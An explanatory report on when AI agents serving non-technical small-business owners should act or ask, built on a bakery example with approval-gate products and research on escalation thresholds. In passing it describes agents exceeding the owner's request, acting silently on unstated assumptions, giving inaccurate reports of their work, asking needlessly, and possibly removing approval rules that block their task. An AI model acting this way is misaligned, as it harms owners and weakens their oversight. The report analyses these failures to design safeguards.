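# When an AI Agent Serving a Non-Technical Owner Should Stop and Ask

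## What it means for an agent to stop and ask

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to choose and carry out actions on a person's behalf. Small firms now give agents office work such as recording expenses, preparing payments and answering customers. Nobody dictates each step, so many times a day the agent has to choose between acting on its best guess and stopping to ask a person. Asking takes that person's time, but going ahead may produce a payment, message or record that the person did not want.

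An agent's owner is the person it works for, who in this report has no training in software or accounting. An agent escalates when it stops and hands a decision to a person instead of acting on it. A check-in is any pause in which the agent asks the owner to answer, approve or review something.

### What the agent can touch

An agent acts through tools, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines as functions with a structured interface that the agent can call, for instance to fetch a bank transaction or send a payment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent uses them. The model reads the request, picks a tool and fills in its parameters, such as the payee and the amount. The tool runs and returns a result. The model then calls another tool, asks the person a question,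 or reports that it has finished.

Some tool calls matter far more than others. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into those that look something up, those that verify a condition, and those that commit, meaning they change something in the world. An agent can read a hundred invoices without moving any money, but paying even one is a commitment.

Bookkeeping requires access to bank transactions and receipts, and permission to assign each item a category. Paying bills requires more permissions, which accounting software already divides among roles. In Intuit's QuickBooks, a clerk can add bills but cannot approve or pay them, an approver can only approve them, and a payer can pay bills but not add them. A company can also have the software hold every bill above $2,000 until someone approves it. This hold is an approval gate, a point where software blocks an action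 until an authorized person approves it.

An agent that answers customers by email needs access to the owner's mailbox. Google lists separate permissions for reading Gmail messages and for sending them, but the permission to manage drafts also covers sending. If the owner wants the agent to draft replies but never send them, the product itself has to block sending.

Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* describes an agent that can work with accounting, payments, contracts, email, files and calendar, following the owner's instructions in plain English. Like several other products, it waits for the owner's approval before anything goes out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, distinguishes the actions a system permits from the request the user made, and argues that software that manages permissions should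 keep the two separate. This distinction is important when an agent has such broad access. Permission to pay bills, for example, is not an instruction to pay a particular bill. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the owner asked for, even if its permissions allow every step.

### What "pay the bills" leaves open

"Pay the bills" leaves several questions open, though it sounds complete: whether to pay now or on the due date, whether to pay in full when a delivery came up short, which supplier to pay first when cash is low, and what to do about a bill that looks odd. "Keep customers happy" is even looser, since it names a result without limiting what the agent may spend to get it.

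She and her colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the request and its context together do not contain enough information to determine which actions the person wanted. It differs from ambiguity, where the words have several meanings. "Pay the bills" may be enough for a bookkeeper who has worked in the same shop for six years, but an agent that started on Monday may need much more information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask, but it pays based on an assumption the user never stated.

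The obvious remedy for an incomplete instruction is a better one. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark paper on agents with incomplete instructions, advises users to specify which data sources the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. It also treats diagnosing a problem, proposing a change and applying it as different outcomes. An owner who writes "Sort out the flour invoice" could mean any of the three.

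No owner can write all of this down, and an agent that demanded it would be useless. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical. It instead calls for an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. Where the scope leaves gaps, the model should generally assume that the person wants what an average, reasonable person would want.

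That default works well for the electricity bill but fails where reasonable owners differ, as they do over late refunds. A latent preference is something the owner wants but has not said. The agent has to infer it from her choices and corrections, or from what people like her want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

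### Three cases at a bakery

Take an invented bakery. The owner has an agent that keeps the books, prepares payments and answers customers, and she has told it to pay the bills and keep customers happy. Three matters come up:

- (a) A flour invoice for $1,840 arrives with new bank details.
- (b) A $62 charge from a hardware shop may be business or personal.
- (c) A customer asks for a $95 refund two days after the deadline.

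Each time the agent interrupts her, it costs her $4 of her time.

The flour invoice may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, but it also fits a well-known fraud. *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, a page from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes criminals who get into legitimate business email accounts and use them to cause unauthorised transfers. IC3 puts the reported losses for 2025 at $3 billion. A gate that holds only bills above $2,000 would let the flour invoice through.

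### Four reasons to ask

The hardware charge is the simplest case. The agent knows the amount and the shop but not what the owner bought or why. It needs to ask a clarifying question, one that requests missing information: "Was the $62 at the hardware shop for the bakery or for you?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the example of a user who says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. They advise naming the missing items, asking for nothing else, and stating what the agent will do once it has them. For small questions, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for joint work between people and agents, adds fixed answers to choose from and a default that applies if no reply comes in time. Here, the default could be to mark the $62 as unsorted and carry on.

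An agent should ask the owner for a missing fact only if she knows it. She probably doesn't know whether the bank details on the flour invoice are correct, because only people at the mill do, so asking her invites a guess. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat this as a gap in verification. The agent should run one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter. For changed bank details, the check has to happen outside the email thread. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* tells businesses to call a number they already know and never one from the message. The agent should therefore ask the owner to make that call: "I have held the flour payment. Please ring the mill on the number you have always used and ask whether they changed banks."

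In the refund case, by contrast, the agent knows the order, the deadline and that the request is two days late, but not what the owner wants. She set a deadline but also wants happy customers, and she hasn't said which matters more. A good question lists the choices: "This request is two days late. Should I refund the $95, offer credit, or decline politely?" Her answer can also apply to other customers. If she adds that two or three days never matter to her, the agent has the basis for a standing rule, which covers a whole kind of action and is set in advance to allow, ask or never.

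If a request is unclear, the agent should ask about it early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at step two would have avoided the wasted work.

Suppose the agent has watched the owner forgive every late customer for a year. It has the facts and a good idea of what she wants, but it still may not have the authority to give away her money. It should ask her to approve the specific action: "Approve a $95 refund to this customer, two days past your deadline?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian contrast this with a generic "are you sure", which people click through without anything concrete to authorise. They also want policy to determine which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can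 manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine.

Asking is sometimes unnecessary when the agent can predict the owner's answer. The owner can avoid such questions by granting the authority once, in a standing rule, but the agent should not assume it has that authority just because she would probably have agreed.

The fourth reason to stop and ask is that an action cannot be undone. The owner can correct a category in the books next week, but money sent by bank transfer may be gone within hours. IC3 tells victims to contact their bank immediately and request a recall, but the recall may fail. It is debatable whether irreversibility should be a separate reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put high-impact changes under authority and treat irreversibility as something that makes every agent error worse, while Liu and colleagues give high-stakes actions their own category. A separate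 category seems right for an owner like this one, because an agent can be wrong about the facts, what the owner wants or what it is allowed to do without knowing it, and the moment before an irreversible step is the last chance for anyone to catch the mistake in time.

When an agent may not be able to undo an action, it should ask about timing and alternatives: "Once I send this I may not be able to get it back. Can it wait until the mill confirms?" Sometimes a less drastic action reduces the risk enough. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it proposes archiving them instead so that the user can recover any that should have been kept.

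Real cases mix these reasons, so it matters which one the agent asks about. Suppose it treats the flour invoice as purely a matter of authority and asks, "Approve $1,840 to the flour mill?" The owner says yes because she knows she ordered flour and owes for it, but the money may still go to a thief.

### An owner who cannot easily check

A software developer who distrusts an agent can write a precise rule for it and test the result. The bakery owner knows things the agent does not, such as what she bought at the hardware shop and which customers come in every Saturday, but she cannot turn that knowledge into exact rules. She would write something like "Ask me about anything over $2,000," which misses the flour invoice. A rule to hold any payment whose bank details have changed since the last one would catch it, but that rule would occur mainly to someone who already knows how the fraud works.

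She may also not understand the agent's question. "Should I post this to repairs or to owner's draw?" is an accurate but poor question about the $62, because "owner's draw" is a bookkeeping term for money the owner takes out for herself. If she picks one just to dismiss the message, her answer will look like an informed one in the record. The agent can get the same information by asking whether the purchase was for the bakery or for home, which she knows.

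Some wrong results go unnoticed, such as a personal purchase recorded among the business expenses. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users must either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record of its steps themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people miss small but important errors in such records. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an agent's work, missed a hidden defect and felt no less confident. An agent therefore cannot conclude much from a month without complaints, since the books may be right or the owner may not have looked.

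### Asking too much and asking too little

Over-asking means asking when the answer would not repay the interruption. Under-asking means acting when it would have.

An over-asking agent at the bakery asks the owner about the electricity bill, the usual milk order and every card payment. Twenty such questions in a day cost her $80 in lost time, more than the whole hardware charge. The habit they create may be worse than the lost time. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could lead a user to confirm everything out of habit. If the flour invoice is the twenty-first question, she taps yes as she did for the other twenty, and asking her has made the bakery no safer.

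An agent that asks too little pays the $1,840 to the new account, books the $62 as a business cost and settles the refund by its own judgment. Some of these mistakes are more likely to be discovered than others. The mill will eventually ask where its money is. The hardware charge may stay in the accounts until a tax adviser finds it, or may never be found. A customer who is refused a refund may just buy bread elsewhere. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note, an agent that proceeds typically does so silently and leaves no record of the assumption it made, so the owner has little to review.

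The same agent can make both errors in one morning, interrupting her about the $62 and paying the flour invoice without asking. Making it more or less cautious across the board would not fix both. One approach is to set an escalation threshold, so that the agent asks instead of acting when its probability of being right is below a set level. This depends on calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

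Even without a calculation, some of the three cases clearly deserve her attention more than others. Asking her before sending $1,840 to an unknown account is worth the $4 it costs, even if most such account changes are innocent. The hardware charge puts much less than $62 at risk, because only its treatment in the books is in doubt and the agent can correct that later. The agent can hold that question and ask it along with other small ones. The refund falls in between. It puts $95 and a customer's goodwill at stake, and if the owner's answer becomes a standing rule, it will also cover the next late request.

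## Products that wait for the owner's approval before paying or sending

Some products set in advance when an agent must stop. The agent can read, calculate and draft freely, but it needs the owner's approval before it pays or sends anything. Two products that became available to small firms in 2026 work this way: Claude for Small Business, from the AI company Anthropic, and Aion Agent, from a company that sells banking, payments, cards and credit to growing businesses. They differ mainly in what counts as approval.

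### What Claude prepares and what the owner decides

Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business in May 2026 as an add-on to Claude Cowork, part of its desktop app. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* describes 15 ready-made workflows for finance, operations, sales, marketing, hiring and customer service. The owner connects her existing tools, such as QuickBooks for accounts, PayPal for payments and refunds, and Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 for email, then picks a job. Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026) reports that at launch, users started every workflow themselves, approved the plan, and signed off before Claude sent, posted or paid anything.

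In the month-end close described in Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, Claude first matches the QuickBooks records against PayPal by amount and date and lists whatever doesn't match. It then flags uncategorized transactions, likely duplicates and expenses without a receipt. The owner explains each flag in ordinary words. If Claude flags the bakery's $62 hardware charge, for example, the owner only has to say whether it was for the shop or for home. Claude then updates a spreadsheet and writes a one-page summary for the accountant. The owner and the accountant still decide whether to change the books.

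The $95 refund would reach her differently, as a draft reply to the customer. Anthropic says the plugin's complaint workflow reads the customer's email, looks up the order and history, and drafts the reply. Nothing goes out until she approves it. But the draft already contains an answer, so if Claude has written a polite refusal, she may fix the tone and send it without considering that she could have offered credit instead.

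### A looser rule since the launch

An early list of the plugin's skills includes none for paying bills. Anthropic's *Small Business*, a later listing, lists 43 workflows, including one called /pay-the-bills, and 37 connectors (links to outside software).

The owner can also set a workflow to run automatically every Monday, at month-end or whenever a new inquiry comes in. Each workflow begins in what Anthropic calls approval mode, where Claude prepares the work and then waits. Once she trusts a workflow, she can let it run on its own schedule. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude for small business*, owners choose how often Claude asks for approval. Payroll is stricter, since Claude prepares it but the owner submits it.

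Anthropic doesn't say whether that choice extends to paying a supplier. In one of its examples, Claude answers a 9 p.m. inquiry with two possible meeting times before the owner wakes up, so some messages can evidently go out without a fresh approval. Even at launch, an owner could skip approving the plan and let a job run from end to end. It would be safer for the bakery owner to assume that the setting could cover payments and to leave approval on for bills.

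### The flour invoice in Claude

Suppose the $1,840 invoice arrives by email. Claude may do nothing about it until a scheduled run begins or the owner asks. Zapier, which makes software that connects apps, gives "Who do I need to pay this week?" as a question that starts /pay-the-bills. Claude then prepares an answer from the bills it can see in her connected accounts. In approval mode, any payment it sets up waits for her to approve it, and she would see a familiar supplier and a normal amount.

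She could also check whether the bank details have changed, since the invoice is in her mailbox and the record of earlier payments is in her accounts. But she has no particular reason to do so unless the agent compares them itself and shows her the difference beside the request for approval. Even then, Claude can tell her only that the details changed, so she still has to ring the mill.

If she doesn't answer, the money stays where it is. That is the right result for a fraudulent invoice, but if the invoice is genuine, the mill goes unpaid and may hold back the next delivery.

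Products differ in what they do when the owner doesn't answer a request for approval. PQSafe's *Add a Telegram Approval Gate* describes an agent that must ask by text message before any payment over $50, and the request expires if the owner doesn't answer. Cubeo AI, another small vendor, keeps the request pending until the person returns. Expiry prevents the owner from approving a payment after the facts have changed, but she may forget the bill. If the request stays pending, she can still see the bill, but she may approve it two weeks later, having forgotten what looked odd. It would be better to let the request expire and keep the unpaid bill on her list.

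How reliably Claude waits for approval also depends on what enforces the wait. Anthropic describes a skill as a set of instructions for a task, and a model can misread instructions. Permissions in the connected software are a stronger barrier, and Anthropic leaves those in place. If the owner connected Claude through a QuickBooks account that can add bills but not pay them, QuickBooks would block the payment. But Anthropic reports that most owners who use the product run businesses with fewer than ten people, and many work alone. An owner like that probably connects her own account, which has full permissions.

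### The flour invoice in Aion

Aion Agent, launched on November 2, 2026, handles tasks ranging from paying bills and following up on invoices to preparing reports for closing the books, according to O'Bannon's *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* (2026). AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a guide for small firms, explains the approval step in more detail.

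Here the agent can start when a bill arrives, without being asked. It works inside Aion, which holds the firm's accounts and bills, and uses its own browser to collect statements from suppliers' websites. It prepares the $1,840 payment and adds it to a queue. The owner reviews a page that lists what the agent has prepared, what needs her approval, what the agent could not reach, and what it has already paid under her advance instructions.

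She can also direct the agent from Slack, Claude or ChatGPT, but typing "yes" there doesn't approve a payment. Someone with approval rights has to sign in to Aion and approve it, and the payment waits until they do. The same rule covers submitting, signing, sending and deleting.

The sign-in gives better evidence of who approved what. In a chat, an employee using the shop's tablet could type "yes", or the owner could type it in answer to something else. An agent might also misread a forwarded email as her consent. Requiring her to sign in makes these mistakes less likely, but it doesn't help her check the bank details, so she could still approve the fraudulent invoice.

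Aion allows one exception, which it calls a standing order. The owner can authorize a recurring payment in advance, to a named payee, on a schedule and up to a set amount. Anything outside those terms still needs her approval. If she has set up a standing order for the flour mill with a limit of $2,000, the fraudulent invoice could arrive when a payment is due. The software would then pay it without asking her if it identifies the payee by the mill's name, but would wait for her approval if it identifies the payee by bank account, because the account details on the invoice are new. Few owners would think to ask which one it uses before turning the feature on.

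AI AdValorem points out that no independent source has published error rates for Aion Agent, and that the launch included a customer's endorsement but no audit. The approval step limits what the agent can do alone, but it doesn't let an owner judge how often the agent prepares payments correctly.

### What an approval gate cannot catch

An approval gate applies only to the actions on its list. According to AI AdValorem, Aion's list covers paying, submitting, signing, sending and deleting, but not recording transactions, even though the agent also keeps the accounting system up to date. The agent could therefore file the $62 hardware charge as a repair without asking anyone. Claude's month-end close does look for bookkeeping problems, but mainly for signs such as a missing category or receipt, so it could miss a personal purchase that has a receipt and a plausible category.

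An approval gate also can't catch a payment the agent fails to prepare. If the flour invoice lands in a spam folder or in a mailbox the owner never connected, the agent prepares no payment and she gets no request. Aion's list of things the agent could not reach helps when a supplier's website rejects a login, but not when the agent never found the bill.

The owner may also miss matters that the agent has seen. Claude's Monday brief highlights the one thing that most needs her attention. This saves her time, but Claude also decides what comes second, and she does not approve the ranking. A customer's late refund request could stay below the top item for weeks even if every approval gate works as designed.

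An owner who finds twenty payments in the queue may approve them all after reading the first three. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that people missed a hidden defect, and an owner who sees a list of familiar suppliers has even less reason to check each payment. Her approval is also hard to reverse. Cubeo AI warns users that the agent acts as soon as they approve, with no undo.

Even a carefully considered approval can be too broad. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides, advises developers to tie each approval to one exact effect under one exact set of conditions, never to a goal. On that view, an owner who approves "pay the flour mill" has not approved every way of paying it. The slides also advise checking the conditions again when the action runs. If she approves a genuine invoice on Monday and new bank details arrive on Wednesday, a payment scheduled for Friday should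 go back to her for approval.

### Limits, rules and a daily review

Spending limits reduce the number of approval requests, so the owner reviews fewer, larger payments. AI AdValorem recommends deciding who may approve payments, setting the limits and writing both down before turning the agent on. It calls the standing-order limit double-edged because the limit makes the agent useful but also determines how much money can move without the owner's approval.

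Lowering a $2,000 limit to $1,000 would catch the flour invoice, but it would also catch every genuine flour bill of that size, and the owner would soon get used to approving them. A rule based on the kind of event works better. The payments company Stripe lets a business require a second person's approval when someone changes a bank account on its Stripe account, creates a payment or issues a refund (*Set up two-party approvals*). The software holds the action until a designated reviewer decides, and if the reviewer refuses, nothing changes. The bakery could apply the same idea to its suppliers by holding any payment to changed bank details.

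Stripe can also require approval for changes to the approval rules themselves. Without this requirement, an agent with broad access might remove a rule that prevents it from finishing its task.

The other common answer is a scheduled review. AI AdValorem suggests spending five minutes each morning on a short queue instead of handling requests throughout the day. For the bakery owner, one sitting would cost much less than twenty separate interruptions at $4 each. But five minutes for twenty items leaves fifteen seconds per item, which is enough time to recognize the mill's name but far too little to call the mill. The saving is real only if the agent separates the odd payment from the routine ones and explains plainly why it is odd. A morning review also delays anything that arrives after it. A bill due next month can wait a day, but a customer who wants an answer about $95 may not.

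An owner's corrections can make later reviews shorter. For example, if she is using one of Claude's skills and says that she chases unpaid invoices after 15 days, Claude saves the change for the next run. This works for preferences she can put into words and for mistakes she notices.

### What the laboratories tell their models

When a product doesn't require approval for an action, the agent has to rely on its own judgment, which the companies that train the models try to shape with written guidance. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic warns that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should therefore look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and doing something else in the meantime, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

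Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because an agent's mistakes can spread further when it works alone. A pause is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also wants Claude to check consequential approvals against other available information. If another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that approval was given, not as the approval itself.

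Aion's sign-in enforces something close to that last point in software. Checking an approval against other information would help more with the flour invoice, because when the owner approves the payment, the agent could ask whether she has phoned the mill about the new account.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. They should generally avoid trivial questions, which users find annoying. They should ask more readily when a task has several steps or high stakes, and less readily when replies are slow to arrive.

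That advice about slow replies needs care in a bakery, because an owner who is baking until noon is slow to notice mistakes as well as to answer questions. For the $62 charge, the agent can make a choice and label it provisional. For the flour invoice, the agent should wait, because a wrong guess may cost $1,840, while waiting may cause a day's delay.

Neither company puts figures on these costs. Their guidance leaves the model to determine whether a $95 refund is trivial and how much uncertainty justifies a question that takes $4 of the owner's time.

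## A cost rule for escalation, tested on eight language models

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) quantified this decision with a rule that compares the average cost of a mistake with the cost of asking a question. They tested how closely eight language models follow it.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is the one the owner would have made. Call the cost of a wrong action c_w and the cost of asking c_l, where the l stands for the owner's labor. A right action costs nothing. An agent that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking costs c_l every time. The agent should ask when asking is cheaper:

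c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, which depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a mistake costs twice as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 50% sure. If a mistake costs a hundred times as much, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure.

A question costs the bakery owner $4. If the agent pays the flour invoice and the new account belongs to a thief, she loses $1,840, so the threshold is 1 − 4/1,840, or 0.998. If she would lose the full $95 when the agent pays a late refund she would have refused, the threshold is 0.958. If correcting the hardware charge later would cost $16, the threshold is 0.75.

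An agent that is 90% sure in all three cases should therefore file the hardware charge itself, at an expected cost of $1.60. It should ask before acting on the refund or paying the invoice, which have expected costs of $9.50 and $184.

The invoice threshold allows one mistake in 460 payments. A bakery has no practical way to establish that an agent is that reliable, because the owner would need to check about 1,400 similar payments without finding a mistake before she could be 95% confident that its error rate was below that level. This is another reason for a standing rule on changed bank details.

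### An older rule with three options

Software designers have weighed these costs for decades. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment.

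Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of acting is:

p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't)

The program does the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, then picks the option with the highest result. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less helpful than a wanted one. This normally produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

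The rule in *Act or Escalate?* is a special case of Horvitz's upper threshold, which becomes 1 − c_l/c_w when doing nothing is not an option, a correct action has zero cost, and a question has the same cost whatever the answer.

The missing option matters in an office, where an agent can often leave a small item such as the hardware charge unsorted for now. LookOut could also do less when unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose.

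Horvitz also let the costs vary with circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. A question worth asking at two in the afternoon may therefore not be worth asking at six in the morning, when the owner has bread in the oven.

### What a wrong confidence estimate costs

An agent can only estimate p, and its estimates may be systematically too high or too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. An agent whose estimates are 5 percentage points too high will start acting when its true chance of being right is 5 points below the proper threshold.

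At the bakery, an agent with that bias would behave as follows.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Proper threshold | Threshold in effect | Expected loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour invoice | $1,840 | 0.998 | 0.948 | $96.00 |
| Late refund | $95 | 0.958 | 0.908 | $8.75 |
| Hardware charge | $16 | 0.75 | 0.70 | $4.80 |

The last column shows the owner's expected loss when the agent only just decides to act. Asking would have cost her $4 each time. The waste at that point equals the bias multiplied by the cost of a mistake, so the same bias wastes 80 cents on the hardware charge and $92 on the invoice.

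Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If the agent's estimates are 5 points too low, it never reports more than 95%, so it asks about every refund and invoice, even when it is certain to be right. That wastes at most $4 per question. For large payments, an owner should prefer an underconfident agent to an overconfident one, as long as it asks few enough questions that she keeps reading them.

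### How the eight models behaved

The experiment used records of real decisions and outcomes. In the four main tasks, a model predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a particular viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check.

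Each trial had two turns. The model first read the case, made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. It then saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person.

In most trials the model also received an accuracy signal, a sentence stating how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases. For a loan, it might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By changing this figure, the researchers could see how high the stated accuracy had to be before a model acted, without relying on the model's own estimate of its accuracy.

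Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. These thresholds differed greatly between models.

| Family | Model with the lower threshold | Model with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
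| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 56% | 397B, 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% | Llama 3.3 70B, over 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one.

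These trials included no stated costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But an owner who picks a product also picks a threshold without seeing it, and a software update that replaces one model with another from the same family could change that threshold. No single threshold would suit the bakery. With a threshold of 91%, the agent would ask about the hardware charge when it was 85% sure, although acting would carry an expected loss of only $2.40. It would also pay the flour invoice without asking when it was 95% sure, at an expected loss of $92.

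The researchers then removed the accuracy signal, so each model had to estimate its own accuracy. They compared its new escalation rate with its earlier behavior to infer the accuracy it seemed to assume. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

A model's confidence can be accurate on average but far too low or too high on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's apparent estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%. But in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments. A bakery agent with the same pattern could ask the owner about refunds unnecessarily and pay doubtful invoices without asking.

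This measure of overconfidence is indirect and assumes that a model uses the same threshold with and without the signal. If removing the signal also makes a model more or less willing to act, some of the apparent overconfidence is a change of threshold. The consequences for the owner are the same either way, but the remedy may differ.

### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried this on two models, stating that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

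| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both to improve overall. With more reasoning alone, its predictions improved but it also escalated less, so it gained nothing overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The two columns aren't a fair comparison of the models because GPT-5-mini's content filter kept it out of the film task.

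In the hardware charge case, a mistake costs four times as much as a question. The practical advice for an owner is to state the costs in the agent's instructions and choose a setting that lets it reason. Even with both measures, and with the accuracy figure provided, Qwen chose wrongly about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

### Training on worked calculations

The researchers got much better results from supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers for the model to imitate. Each example showed the model how to take the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. At 91% accuracy, a ratio of 4 gives 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate.

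After training on three of the main tasks, with cost ratios from 2 to 50, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between 98.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and on how the prompt worded the costs. It also got every case right in the film task, which it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned a procedure that carried over to new material.

But the signal supplied the accuracy figure, which was the hardest part of the answer. When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

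Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because at very high or very low cost ratios almost any estimate, including a made-up one, leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. At the bakery, an invented 80% would produce the right decision on the suspicious flour invoice, but it would also make the agent ask about every genuine bill of that size.

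A bakery's agent isn't told how often it is right about late refunds. A product could estimate this by recording the agent's suggestions and the owner's decisions, but a small shop would take months to collect enough of them, and the record would be only as reliable as the owner's checking.

### Newer models

The rule requires a model to estimate a probability accurately and to act on it once the costs are known. Later research has separated these two skills, and the best models have become fairly good at acting on the probability.

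In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. In some prompts, they asked for a probability. In others, they asked for a decision and stated a cutoff, how much worse one error was than the other, or the odds of a bet. They chose these values so that all three called for the same decision. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers. Weaker models were much less consistent.

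Cheaper models had done badly earlier in the year. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would gain a point for a right answer, lose a stated penalty for a wrong one, and score zero if they abstained. The models still answered almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference. The two studies may disagree partly because Wang and colleagues used exam questions, which models have learned to answer, and partly because many of their models were small. An owner usually doesn't know whether her product uses a small model.

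Software can apply the threshold in the model's place. When Wang and colleagues did this using each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored better. On the hardest exam with high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time. The threshold was right, but the models' confidence figures were too poor for it to work well.

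Those figures remain unreliable in some of the strongest models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Fable 5 did better when it received only the relevant files. Where it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. But where it stated between 80% and 89%, only 13 of 20 answers were right. The study was small and had a single author. Its grading program also marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

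Suppose the bakery's agent had the same gap as GPT-5.6-sol, so that it was 98% confident but right 82% of the time. It would still ask about the flour invoice, where the threshold is 99.8%. It would settle the hardware charge without asking, which would be the right choice because 82% is still above the 75% threshold. But it would also pay the refund without asking, taking an expected loss of about $17 to avoid a question that costs $4.

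The gap can be far wider on very hard work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in mathematics that it estimated it could probably solve. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimate of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%. Bookkeeping is much easier, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over. The more useful finding is that the model had a higher success rate on problems it rated more likely to be solved. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

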